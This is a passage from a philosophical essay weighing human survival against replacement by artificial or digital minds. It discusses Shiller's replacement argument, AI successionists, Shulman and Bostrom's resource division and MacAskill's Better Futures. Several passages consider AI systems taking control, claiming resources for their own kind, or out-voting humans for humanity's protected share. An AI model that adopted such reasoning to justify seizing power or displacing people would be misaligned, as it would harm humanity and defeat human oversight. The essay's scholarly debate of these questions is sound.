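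One proposal avoids such comparisons by rescaling every theory so that each has the same amount at stake in the choice. If the only options are survival and extinction, the decision then depends on whether you have more confidence in the theories that favour survival or in those that favour extinction. This prevents a theory with enormous stakes from dominating the decision, but a theory on which extinction would be slightly better then counts as much as one on which it would be a catastrophe.

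Keeping the choice open is still a good reason not to end humanity soon, because people disagree deeply about what is valuable and have had little time to work it out. But this reason weakens as people learn more, and disappears if they lose the ability to learn or to act on what they find. It is also a reason to preserve whoever has that ability, human or not.

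## Which beings would have to survive

If people should keep humanity going so that someone can learn what matters and act on it, artificial minds might serve that purpose as well as human beings do. Many who want humanity to survive would not accept this, but they disagree about what would count as survival. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, shows that philosophers use the word in several ways, often without noticing. Someone who says that humanity must continue could be asking for any of these:

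- The species: there must be living members of *Homo sapiens*.
- A continuous culture: there must be people who know about earlier generations and carry on some of what they did.
- Heirs: there must be beings whose values grew out of ours through changes we could endorse, whatever their bodies are like.
- Valuers of any kind: there must be conscious beings who can appreciate things, wherever they came from.

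A few cases separate them. Johann Frick imagined human generations that come and go like mayflies, each inheriting nothing from earlier generations and unaware that they existed. He thought the species would survive but that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. Mogensen imagines the reverse, a future with no human organisms but with billions of emulated minds running on computers. These minds derive from scans of people who lived long before and have psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. The table also includes Finneron-Burns's example of a virus that destroys people's ability to reason, and a dictatorship that trains its subjects to enjoy cruelty. The emulated minds are assumed to be conscious, and the mind in W is assumed to love music.

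| Future | Species | Continuous culture | Heirs | Valuers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayfly generations | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Humans who cannot reason | Yes | No | No | Doubtful |
| Emulated human minds | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans trained to enjoy cruelty | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| W | No | No | No | Yes |

### Whether the species is enough

Hardly anyone who writes about human extinction seems to care only whether the species survives. In one of Finneron-Burns's cases, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. She doubts that anyone worried about extinction would be reassured that *Homo sapiens* still exists. She has the same doubt about the virus, and about a future in which every human leads a wretched life.

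She concludes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so that it ends if any of these goes. The inclusion of flourishing is hard to accept. Suppose a tyranny makes everyone's life wretched for two centuries and then falls, and people's lives become good again. On her definition, humanity went extinct and later came back, even though the same families lived in the same towns throughout. It seems better to say that humanity survived but that its survival was worth very little during that time. Finneron-Burns notes that Frick's view is open to both readings, since he wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state" without saying whether flourishing is part of what humanity is or part of what makes it valuable. If flourishing is part of the definition, M, the future of human misery, already violates the requirement that humanity survive. Otherwise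 M satisfies it, and the requirement needs the extra clause about lives worth living to exclude M.

### Continuity and endorsement

Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the ones that die. The comparison leaves open how many trees make a forest and whether a forest survives if somebody gradually replants it with a different species.

Someone who requires a continuous culture would say that it can, provided that enough passes from the old trees to the new. This continuity can't require much direct knowledge of the distant past. People today know almost nothing about what anyone believed 20,000 years ago, but each generation in between learned from the one before. The mayfly generations don't learn even from the one before. But a culture passed down continuously can still develop in any direction, and even the dictatorship's subjects may have kept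 their grandparents' language, recipes and songs.

This is why some would look at how people's values change. According to Mogensen, those who want to conserve humanity as an existing valuable thing will naturally ask how similar future beings are to us in mind and body, and may exclude descendants who have become radically alien. Those who care instead about the quality of the values that will govern the future should not mind how strange our descendants become, "provided that they become alien for the right reasons". Mogensen calls this condition a constraint on the "ratifiability" of the steps that lead from us to them.

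It is hard to say who must approve the changes. If people now alive must approve of the result, the test rules out moral progress that they cannot yet understand, as a test set by eighteenth-century slaveholders might have ruled out ours. If each generation only has to approve of the next step, a long series of approved steps could end in something that everyone at the start would have found monstrous. A dictatorship can also obtain approval by controlling what people hear. The most plausible test is whether people would accept a change after learning the relevant facts and hearing the best arguments against it, without being manipulated. Nobody can run this test on a society a thousand years from now, but it does distinguish giving up cruelty after debate from being drugged into accepting it.

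Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of humanity allow for such heirs. Finneron-Burns reports that Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and that Ord would include any new kinds of moral agents that we "somehow give rise to". She suspects that they care about what humans can do rather than about humans themselves. If so, it is odd that both definitions depend on where the beings come from. The mind in W did not originate on Earth and nobody here gave rise to it, so neither definition includes it, however wise it is. Unless ancestry also matters to Bostrom and Ord, they have no reason to exclude that mind.

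### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller accepts the consequence that most people would want to avoid. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, love, creativity and the appreciation of beauty.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
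3. The resources that keep human beings alive could then support artificial beings with much better lives.
4. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, so the cost to existing people would be low.
6. So once such beings are possible, people should bring about the end of the human race and devote its resources to them.

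The main moral premise is the fourth, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it by noting that most people think it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for our own gain, even though the people who will suffer from it would never have been born if we had acted differently. Since we wouldn't be making those people worse off than they would have been, the wrong must consist in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. Shiller argues that there is then no clear line between a duty not to choose the worse future and a duty to choose the better one. He adds that almost every large policy does some harm in the far future, so if only harms counted, people could hardly do anything.

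This is a good argument, and rejecting the total view is not enough to answer it. Someone who thinks extra happy lives are neutral can still hold that whoever exists should have as good a life as possible. The argument's weakness is that this principle covers only well-being. Even if the principle is right about well-being, it may leave out other reasons that bear on the same choice.

Shiller's conclusion is milder than its wording suggests. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each generation being smaller than the last, or people having artificial children instead of biological ones. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing", but does not say that anyone should lose the right to have a human child or that people who refused to be replaced would be doing wrong. In a footnote, however, he finds it about equally plausible that people should replace all animal life on Earth,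 which would end the suffering of wild animals.

Shiller answers three objections. One is that imperfection gives human lives their depth. He agrees that obstacles can make a life better, but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have the ideal number of them. He adds that designers could give artificial beings whatever failings would do them good. Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead. He expects this to be harder than starting from scratch, and says human bodies would still need a lot of food and space.

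The third objection is that humanity adds to the world's diversity. Shiller replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain anyway. Even a single village on a planet otherwise populated by artificial beings would satisfy someone who wants only the species to survive. The villagers might even keep up a continuous culture if they went on reading and composing.

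### What the replacements could not replace

Shiller challenges his critics to name something valuable in us that artificial beings could not have. The only obvious candidate he finds is naturalness, meaning that undirected natural forces produced us, and he thinks treating that as a chief virtue is ad hoc.

A follower of G. A. Cohen, who held that valuable things deserve some protection from better replacements, would refuse the challenge because listing features is the wrong way to look for what would be lost. A perfect copy of a painting has every feature we admire in the original, but a museum that owns the copy still has a reason not to burn the original. This seems right, but Shiller has two replies. First, Cohen's protection gives way when the replacement is good enough, and Shiller's artificial beings are supposed to be much better off than we are. Second, human generations already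 replace one another. If artificial children grew up among human beings, learned their songs and argued with them about politics, they might be a continuation of what came before and not a copy of it. Conservatives would then have to decide whether they treasure a kind of body or a way of life.

Bernard Williams (2006) gives a different reply in *The Human Prejudice*. He denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which human beings are important or unimportant. He argues that they are more important to us, which is to be expected because we are human ourselves. For example, rescuers who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building do not first ask how rational or self-aware each one is.

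Critics call this "speciesism" and compare it to racism. Williams thinks people defend the two differently. Racists who had to justify themselves usually appealed to something besides race, such as supposed differences in intelligence, and these claims were false. People who favour human beings mostly offer no further reason. Williams admits that this doesn't prove they are free of prejudice. But a critic who thinks rationality or self-awareness should count instead of being human has to explain why those matter, and without a cosmic point of view, the only answer is that they matter to us, as being human does.

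According to Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, the bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that the difference is accidental, because racists could also have treated race as a reason that needed no support. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that a contingent fact about us can still be a deep one. This reply succeeds as a defence of Williams's description, but it does not remove the worry, since a racist who cited only race would be no better than one who invented statistics. Grau claims only that being human can matter morally, and does not try to say when or how much.

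In his best argument, Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who know our history well. They conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform and that things will never go better in this part of the universe until we are gone. Williams does not see how people who reject the human prejudice could be sure that they were entitled to resist. The only question left, he thinks, is "Which side are you on?" Those who resist would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as members of a threatened culture appeal to loyalty to their own group.

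Shiller's case differs from the alien case because his artificial beings do not exist yet. Refusing aliens who needed our planet to live on would harm them, but if people never build the artificial beings, there are no such beings to harm. That makes loyalty to our own kind easier to defend. Once the beings exist, however, they can be loyal to their own kind too. The blog post *Alignment and succession* argues that it is permissible for people and their descendants to go on living and holding power even if someone has "proved" that something else would be better. A commenter asks why AI systems shouldn't reason the same way and claim everything for themselves. Loyalty cannot settle this dispute, because it gives each side a reason to favour itself.

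It also doesn't show that one future is better than another. Finneron-Burns uses Williams to explain why human bodies should count. From the point of view of the cosmos it may not matter who writes the symphonies, but it matters to us because we feel a kinship with our own species. She concludes that a future in which other intelligent beings carry on without us is no better than extinction. But a father who would rescue his own daughter before a stranger's would still think it mattered whether the other child lived if his daughter died. Kinship might explain a preference for V over W, but it gives no reason to be indifferent between W and E, the world with no conscious beings in it.

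### Whether anyone would be there

Critics can also attack Shiller's first premise, for which he offers only a short argument. He argues that artificial parts can already copy the main functions of neurons with growing success, so people could in time build something that behaves as we do because it works as we do. There would then be considerable pressure to think that it also has experiences. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt this, and especially to doubt that we could ever know. He answers that such doubts do not affect the moral question, and that a better understanding of minds might one day remove them.

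The doubts still matter for anyone who has to decide before then. Suppose a human future is worth 900 units, and an artificial one is worth 9,000 if the new minds are conscious and nothing if they are not. Someone who maximises expected welfare should accept replacement as soon as the chance that they are conscious exceeds 10%. This would strike many people as reckless, because if the new minds were not conscious, there might be nobody left to discover the mistake. The machines' own claims to be conscious would be weak evidence if they had learned to talk from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings. Gradual replacement of the kind Shiller describes helps a little, since people could stop halfway, but only if they learned something new in the meantime.

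### The case for AI successors since 2025

Some prominent technologists, whom the journalist Sigal Samuel calls AI successionists, now hold views close to Shiller's. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel 2026) describes a symposium on how to create a "worthy successor", which Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised in New York in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness, by which he meant the capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame, and humanity to a torch that happens to be carrying it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, we should let it.

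Faggella requires the successor to have the flame, so he is asking for valuers of some kind. The cosmologist Martin Rees similarly thinks we should step aside for successors if they are conscious, judging by the title of his interview on Faggella's programme, The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*. The blogger Scott Alexander asks for more. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, he writes that he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were conscious, were clearly many distinct individuals, and had art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He thinks a machine with almost any goal would study physics because it is useful, but that music might disappear. W, with its copies of a single mind, would probably fail his test of individuality.

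Other successionists mention no such condition. Samuel quotes Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, as having "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and as placing faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. But intelligent systems may not be conscious, so Verdon's successors could be Bostrom's "Disneyland without children". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, comparing AI systems to children, whom no parent would want to be able to switch off. Asked about AI wiping out humanity, he said there was nothing "sacred about human DNA". Most people who fear extinction could agree with him about DNA, since they want a culture or a set of values to survive. The comparison with children doesn't justify accepting extinction either, because parents can let a child outgrow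 them without agreeing to let it kill the family.

One critic, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks that few people hold such beliefs but that they have great influence. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) likens the wish to replace or remake humanity to twentieth-century eugenics. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) adds that this new label hides a larger group, who reject replacement by separate machines but want transformed versions of themselves, such as uploaded minds, to take over from the biological species. Torres condemns both hopes, which makes sense if the species has to survive. For someone who wants humanity to have heirs, the difference between the two groups matters most, and it also matters a good deal whether everyone could freely accept or refuse the transformation.

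*Why I am not a successionist* draws the line in nearly the same place by contrasting two cases. In the first, chimpanzees evolve into human beings. In the second, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The post favours a future that belongs to our actual descendants, even if it comes more slowly and contains less total welfare. The llama example is persuasive partly because the llamas sterilise the chimpanzees without their consent. If the chimpanzees had brought up the llamas as their own and chosen to have no other young, the second case would be much closer to the first.

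Giving AI systems control is a separate proposal, because human beings could survive under their rule. An essay in Forethought's newsletter recommends handing control to AIs that reflect on moral arguments, arguing that they are likely to be wiser and more virtuous than people. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even the optimistic versions of this proposal leave little room for self-determination. The human species, and perhaps its culture, could continue while people decided nothing important for themselves, so anyone who shares Teslo's objection has to ask for more than survival.

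### What V has that W lacks

W meets only one of the four requirements, that there be valuers of some kind, and only if the mind in W appreciates something. W has 1,000 units of welfare and V has 900. To find out what a defender of V thinks W lacks, we can improve W in stages while keeping its welfare the same.

| Version of W | Requirements it meets |
|---|---|
| One contented mind, copied many times | None |
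| The copies also love music | Valuers |
| They are varied individuals and not copies | Valuers |
| People also created them, taught them human history and endorsed the values they came to hold | Valuers, heirs, continuous culture |

If someone is satisfied once the minds differ from one another, they were defending variety rather than humanity. If they still prefer V to the last version, they must think human bodies, apart from anything people do or feel with them, are worth more than 100 units, which is very hard to defend.

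A defender of V can most plausibly stop objecting to W between the third version and the last. Stopping there means claiming that a future is worse if it has no connection with human history, meaning that nobody in it remembers us, continues what we began or holds values that grew out of ours. Nobody in the third version of W would miss any of this, so the loss can't be one of welfare, and the defender has to claim that it outweighs 100 units. A defender who finds that claim too strong can appeal to loyalty instead and say that human beings may side with their own. But then a visitor who belonged to neither side would have no reason to prefer V.

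## Sharing the future among rival values

People who prefer V and people who prefer W have to compete over the future only if it can't contain both. The universe may be large enough for humanity's descendants to live in one part of it while the happy minds of W fill the rest. Whether both sides could accept this depends on how much of the universe each needs.

### Satiable and insatiable values

A value is satiable if limited resources are enough to realise it almost completely. The survival of humanity is satiable, because if ten billion people go on living around one star, giving them another galaxy doesn't add to humanity's survival. Frick's wish for a long human history requires a lot of time but few stars, and preserving wild nature on Earth requires only the Earth.

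Total welfare is insatiable, because twice as many stars could support twice as many happy lives. Some values that have a ceiling are also insatiable in practice, as *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill, finm and Forethought, 2025) explains. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, anything humanity does may change the total only slightly, and over such a small range value rises almost in a straight line, so each extra galaxy matters about as much as the one before.

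### Shulman and Bostrom's division

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being out of resources than humans can. They think conscious digital minds could be super-beneficiaries because they might need few resources to run, think thousands of times faster than people and feel more intense pleasures. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. On a simple utilitarian view, people should then hand over everything to these minds and let humanity die out once it is no longer useful.

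Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources.

| Policy | Humans | Super-beneficiaries | On the total view | From an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Far worse than B | Best |
| B | 0% | 100% | Best | Humanity may die out |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as B | Perhaps 90% as good as A, or better |

Policy C preserves humanity with a much smaller loss of welfare. If W would contain 1,000 units of welfare with all the resources, it would contain 999.9 with 99.99% of them. Choosing V over W sacrificed 100 units, but keeping humanity alive alongside W sacrifices at most 0.1. Someone who thinks survival is worth even one unit should therefore prefer to share, and whether it is worth 15 units or 150 no longer affects this choice.

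The figures for C assume enormous economic growth. If world income is $100 trillion a year, a 0.01% share is $10 billion, or $1.25 a year for each of eight billion people. The economy would have to become 10,000 times larger before that share matched what people have now. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make growth on this scale possible, but people would starve if they accepted the 0.01% before that growth happened.

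The agreement also has to last once the digital minds exist. If they can copy themselves quickly, giving each one a vote will soon give them control of the government, and an equal basic income for everyone will shrink until no human can live on it. On the total view, it would still do more good to give them the last 0.01% too.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same. They acknowledge that it may be wrong to engineer a being's preferences to secure its consent, as many people would think if parents did so by altering their children's genes. They also propose limits on copying, and argue that societies would impose similar limits on humans if they could have a baby every few minutes.

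This second argument is persuasive because it applies the same rule to both kinds of mind. Guaranteeing humans a fixed share is harder to defend. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. But a digital mind facing deletion because no hardware is available could reasonably ask why a human should keep enough energy to support 120 lives like its own.

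The answer may depend on why the digital minds have the stronger claim. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish a single mind that benefits more than any human from a large group of minds that benefits more only because of its size. Someone who doubts that many small claims add up to a large one could reject the group's stronger claim on that basis, but not the single mind's.

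### When a constraint is expensive

Policy C works because people can meet the requirement that "humanity must continue" in one place, whereas other constraints apply everywhere. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must be recognisably human in its values. Supporters of this view can share the universe with those who want a very different successor if it requires only that there always be a human civilisation somewhere, but not if it requires human values to govern every galaxy.

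A constraint that applies everywhere can still sacrifice little if it forbids only what nobody much wants. Shulman and Bostrom think a ban on creating extremely miserable minds could be part of a compromise, because humanity can thrive without such minds and many moral views condemn creating them. More is lost when a ban covers something that others value highly. Suppose that copies of a single mind produce ten times as much welfare as varied minds with the same resources. Reserving 1% of resources for varied minds loses less than 1% of the possible welfare, whereas banning copies would lose 90%. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that societies might ban the very highest goods. It compares this to existing bans on psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might regard as bans on the best experiences available.

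Constraints are also a heavy burden when people must meet them early. The resources needed to protect humanity this century may be a tiny share of what the galaxy could provide later, but they have to come out of what people have now. Delay has a similar effect. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) distinguishes the aim that life from Earth should "eventually" reach its full potential from the aim that it should do so "soon enough" for people now alive to benefit. Waiting two centuries to settle the galaxy would waste very little of a future that lasts billions of years, but everyone who might otherwise have lived to see it would miss out.

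### Moral trade

Rival groups can often do better by trading than by simply dividing the future between them. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he gives up meat. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he enjoys vegetarian food and is glad that more money will go to the poor. Victoria cares more about animals than about poverty, and thinks the deal roughly doubles the good she does for them. Both think the trade makes the world better.

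People can trade even when they want opposite things. Suppose one person plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against it. If the gifts would cancel out, both should prefer to give the $2,000 to a charity they agree on.

Ord thinks people who accept side constraints can trade too, as long as they don't agree to break one. Someone who believes that nobody may ever end humanity can't trade away permission to do it, but could give up every other galaxy in return for a guarantee that humanity will be safe in this one. A strict rule against breaking promises can help, because other people can rely on someone who follows it. Consequentialists may need contracts or penalties, since most versions of consequentialism require breaking a deal if doing so would have better results.

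Trade is especially attractive before anyone knows who will have power. Suppose two groups each have an even chance of controlling everything. One cares only about humanity's survival. The other cares only about total welfare and would let humanity die out if it won. Without a deal, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving, and expected welfare is at most about half of what it could be. If they agree that whoever wins will carry out policy C, humanity survives either way and welfare reaches 99.99% of its maximum.

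Governments could try something similar. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* is a forum post about agreements over a world with human-level AI. A reader who commented on it in March 2026 thinks the United States and China would both gain by guaranteeing each other some minimum influence over the future. The reader also worries that two powers spreading into space would threaten each other, fight, or waste resources in a race. The reader would rather they built one superintelligent system together.

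Ord identifies two problems of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is avoiding meat and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Checking or penalties can deal with the first problem, but no contract can show what someone would have done without it. People also have an incentive to behave badly so that others will pay them to stop. Ord also notes that a moral trade is sure to improve the world only by the standards of those who take part. Future people and wild animals can't take part, so a fair bargain between V's supporters and W's supporters could still be terrible for them.

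### Convergence, bargaining and threats

People would have less need to bargain if they came to agree about values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that they probably won't. People with different moral views agree today about the importance of health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, a hedonist might want to create minds in undifferentiated bliss, while someone who values achievement would think such a future had lost almost everything of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done little moral reflection so far, so views that are close today may end up very far apart after much more of it.

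They also argue that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the facts may seem so alien that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there aren't, people who begin with different attitudes have little reason to end up with the same ones. The argument is stronger if there are no moral facts. If there are, careful people with excellent evidence might discover them and want to act on them, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that convergence is more likely in that case.

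They place more hope in bargaining. In one of their examples, most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society, and a minority wants as much welfare as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted.

This works much less well between two insatiable values. Suppose two groups of utilitarians control equal resources but disagree about which experiences are best, and each thinks the other's favourite is worthless. If they split the universe, each gets 50% of what it wants. They can do better only by creating what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a "hybrid good". If there is a kind of life that both groups consider 70% as good as their favourite, filling the universe with it gives each group 70% of what it wants. If the best hybrid is only 40% as good, they should split the universe instead. In a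 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill guessed that good hybrids would be rare, because the very best things are probably much better than things slightly different from them.

So a defender of human survival can probably reach a good bargain with a defender of total welfare, but defenders of total welfare may not reach one with each other. Groups that were easy to satisfy early on might also compete for every galaxy later, since Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that very rich people who have what they need may still want unlimited amounts of something else.

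Threats could ruin all of this. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over resources. If some of these threats fail and their makers carry them out, the harm could be enormous. Suppose that 99% of resources go to creating good things and 1% to carrying out threats, and that each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good. The total is then 99 − 100, or −1, so the future is slightly worse than nothing. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that extortion was his biggest worry about sharing power widely.

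An absolute constraint makes its defenders easy to threaten. If someone gives humanity's survival priority over everything else, a blackmailer who can endanger humanity can demand everything else from them. Someone who gives survival a finite weight will refuse if the demand is large enough. Defenders of the constraint could commit themselves never to give in, but they would then have to let humanity end if a blackmailer carried out the threat anyway. A constraint that only forbids them from ending humanity themselves avoids this dilemma, because refusing a blackmailer's demand isn't the same as ending humanity.

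### Whether survival secures much of what matters

After working through these arguments, MacAskill estimated that if humanity survives, the future will on average be about 5% to 10% as good as it could be, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%. If he is right, keeping humanity alive secures only a small part of the value the future could have.

MacAskill (2025) makes the point with a calculation in *Better Futures*. *Surviving* is the chance of avoiding an early catastrophe that destroys nearly all future value, such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if people avoid such a catastrophe, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the future's expected value is the product of the two.

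Suppose Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, so the future is worth 8% of the best possible future. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising Flourishing to 100% without reducing the risk would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would be as good as removing all the risk, since 80% of 12.5% is also 10%.

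The table includes two more of MacAskill's examples and one with a much higher value for Flourishing.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from removing the risk | Gain from perfecting the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points |

Perfecting the future offers the larger gain whenever Surviving is higher than Flourishing, so it matters a lot whether Flourishing is really as low as 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse define these percentages through gambles. A future is worth 10% of the best future if getting it for certain is just as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction.

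MacAskill and colleagues imagine a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives on a restored Earth or beyond. They admit that this seems intuitively far better than the gamble, but they think the intuition is wrong. A society could seem ideal to its members and still waste most of its potential, for example by remaining small, by treating conscious digital minds as property or by misunderstanding what makes lives go well.

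A defender of additional values has a good reason to side with intuition, because if humanity's survival is worth a great deal in itself, every future in which it survives already has that value, and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction looks terrible. Someone who would give up common-sense utopia only for a 90% chance of the best future should value that utopia at 90% of the best future. If she also expects survival to lead to something that good, the last row of the table applies to her, and she should put survival first. MacAskill's calculation assumes that a surviving humanity would still miss most of what matters, so it doesn't show that survival has little value of its own.

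The most common reply is that quality is harder to influence. With MacAskill's first pair of figures, one percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight of Surviving. But people have some idea how to prevent pandemics, and almost everyone wants to avoid dying in one. They disagree about what would make the distant future better, and later generations could undo their work. If a given effort could raise Surviving by one point but Flourishing by only a twentieth of a point, it would do more good if directed at survival. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view. He replies that far fewer people work on Flourishing, and claims only that its priority is roughly comparable to that of Surviving.

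Carl Shulman raised a different objection in a comment on the same work. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the value of the future may be the product of many factors, such as how people treat digital minds and what they think welfare is. Shulman argues that if there are many factors, people who fix one will still get most of the others wrong. MacAskill answers that this depends on how many factors there are. If there are five factors and each is at 50%, the future is worth about 3% of the best possible future, and perfecting one factor raises this to about 6%. With a hundred factors at 50%, perfecting one also doubles the value, but the result is still almost nothing.

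### Fixing values too early

People could do lasting harm through lock-in, which happens when values or institutions become so firmly established that later generations can't change them. A world government could cause lock-in by suppressing every rival, and the first people to settle other star systems could cause it by claiming nearly all the resources that anyone will ever reach. MacAskill has argued that societies are often open to change at first and rigid later, and that the present may be an unusually open period.

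The philosopher Eric Schliesser calls these claims contentious in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Crooked Timber, 2022). He also objects that MacAskill and his movement have appointed themselves humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. This is a serious objection to choosing values for later generations, though it counts less against trying to stop anyone from choosing for them.

Ord and MacAskill's first proposal for avoiding lock-in was the *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from disaster and debates what a good future would be before committing to one. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes the economist's main criticism, which is that countless small choices already add up, within decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. To prevent this for centuries, a global authority would have to be far more powerful and intrusive than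 one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. Such an authority might become permanent, which is the kind of lock-in the long reflection was supposed to prevent.

MacAskill now prefers a more general idea, which he explains in *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026). A viatopia is a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be, and the long reflection is one form it could take. He compares people today to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but can still climb to higher ground and look around. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to trade and avoid war, and good ways to reflect and make decisions together.

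MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which means aiming at a particular ideal society, and with "protopianism", which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. Earlier utopias often look horrifying now, and he expects later generations to think the same of ours. He thinks protopianism gives too little guidance when many huge problems arise at once. Following it might mean, for example, developing AI as quickly as possible to cure diseases, even if this made a disastrous lock-in more likely.

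Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, suggested viatopia might be "slightly vacuous", since it amounts to saying that people should reach a state likely to lead to a good future. MacAskill replied that the concept is meant to organise people's thinking, and that it rules some things out, such as giving an AI system a favourite moral theory and letting it take charge. Charbel Raphael likes the idea but doubts that any single framework is enough, and would combine it with local experiments and a budget for urgent problems. He thinks the hardest part is making viatopia a shared aim, because shared values usually come from history rather than design.

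### Whether keeping futures open is a constraint

MacAskill's list includes "preserving optionality", which means keeping many different futures possible. This restricts what people may do, even though it sounds neutral between rival values. People convinced that artificial successors should replace humanity, or that extinction would be best, would have to wait. A believer could never permanently commit her whole society to one faith.

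People can't keep every future open. Settling a distant galaxy ends the possibility of leaving it untouched, but waiting too long puts it out of reach because the universe is expanding. Some options also aren't worth keeping, since few people would want later generations to be free to torture whole populations. To decide which futures to protect, people need at least a rough idea of which ones might be good. Keeping options open also requires that someone, human or not, survive to choose among them.

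It is therefore a substantive but fairly modest constraint. People who disagree about V and W can both accept it if each side thinks its own view might be mistaken, or fears that the other would win an immediate contest. Those who are certain of their values and confident of winning have much less reason to accept it.

The requirement also conflicts with some other arrangements in MacAskill's proposal. He wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, which means fixing some institutions in place. In the interview, he discussed the American constitutional convention, where delegates agreed within a few months on procedures that left later generations free to debate and change a great deal. But procedures alone wouldn't protect humanity under policy C, because if digital minds became the majority, they could vote to take back the last 0.01%. Humans would be safe only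 if nobody could ever reopen that part of the agreement.
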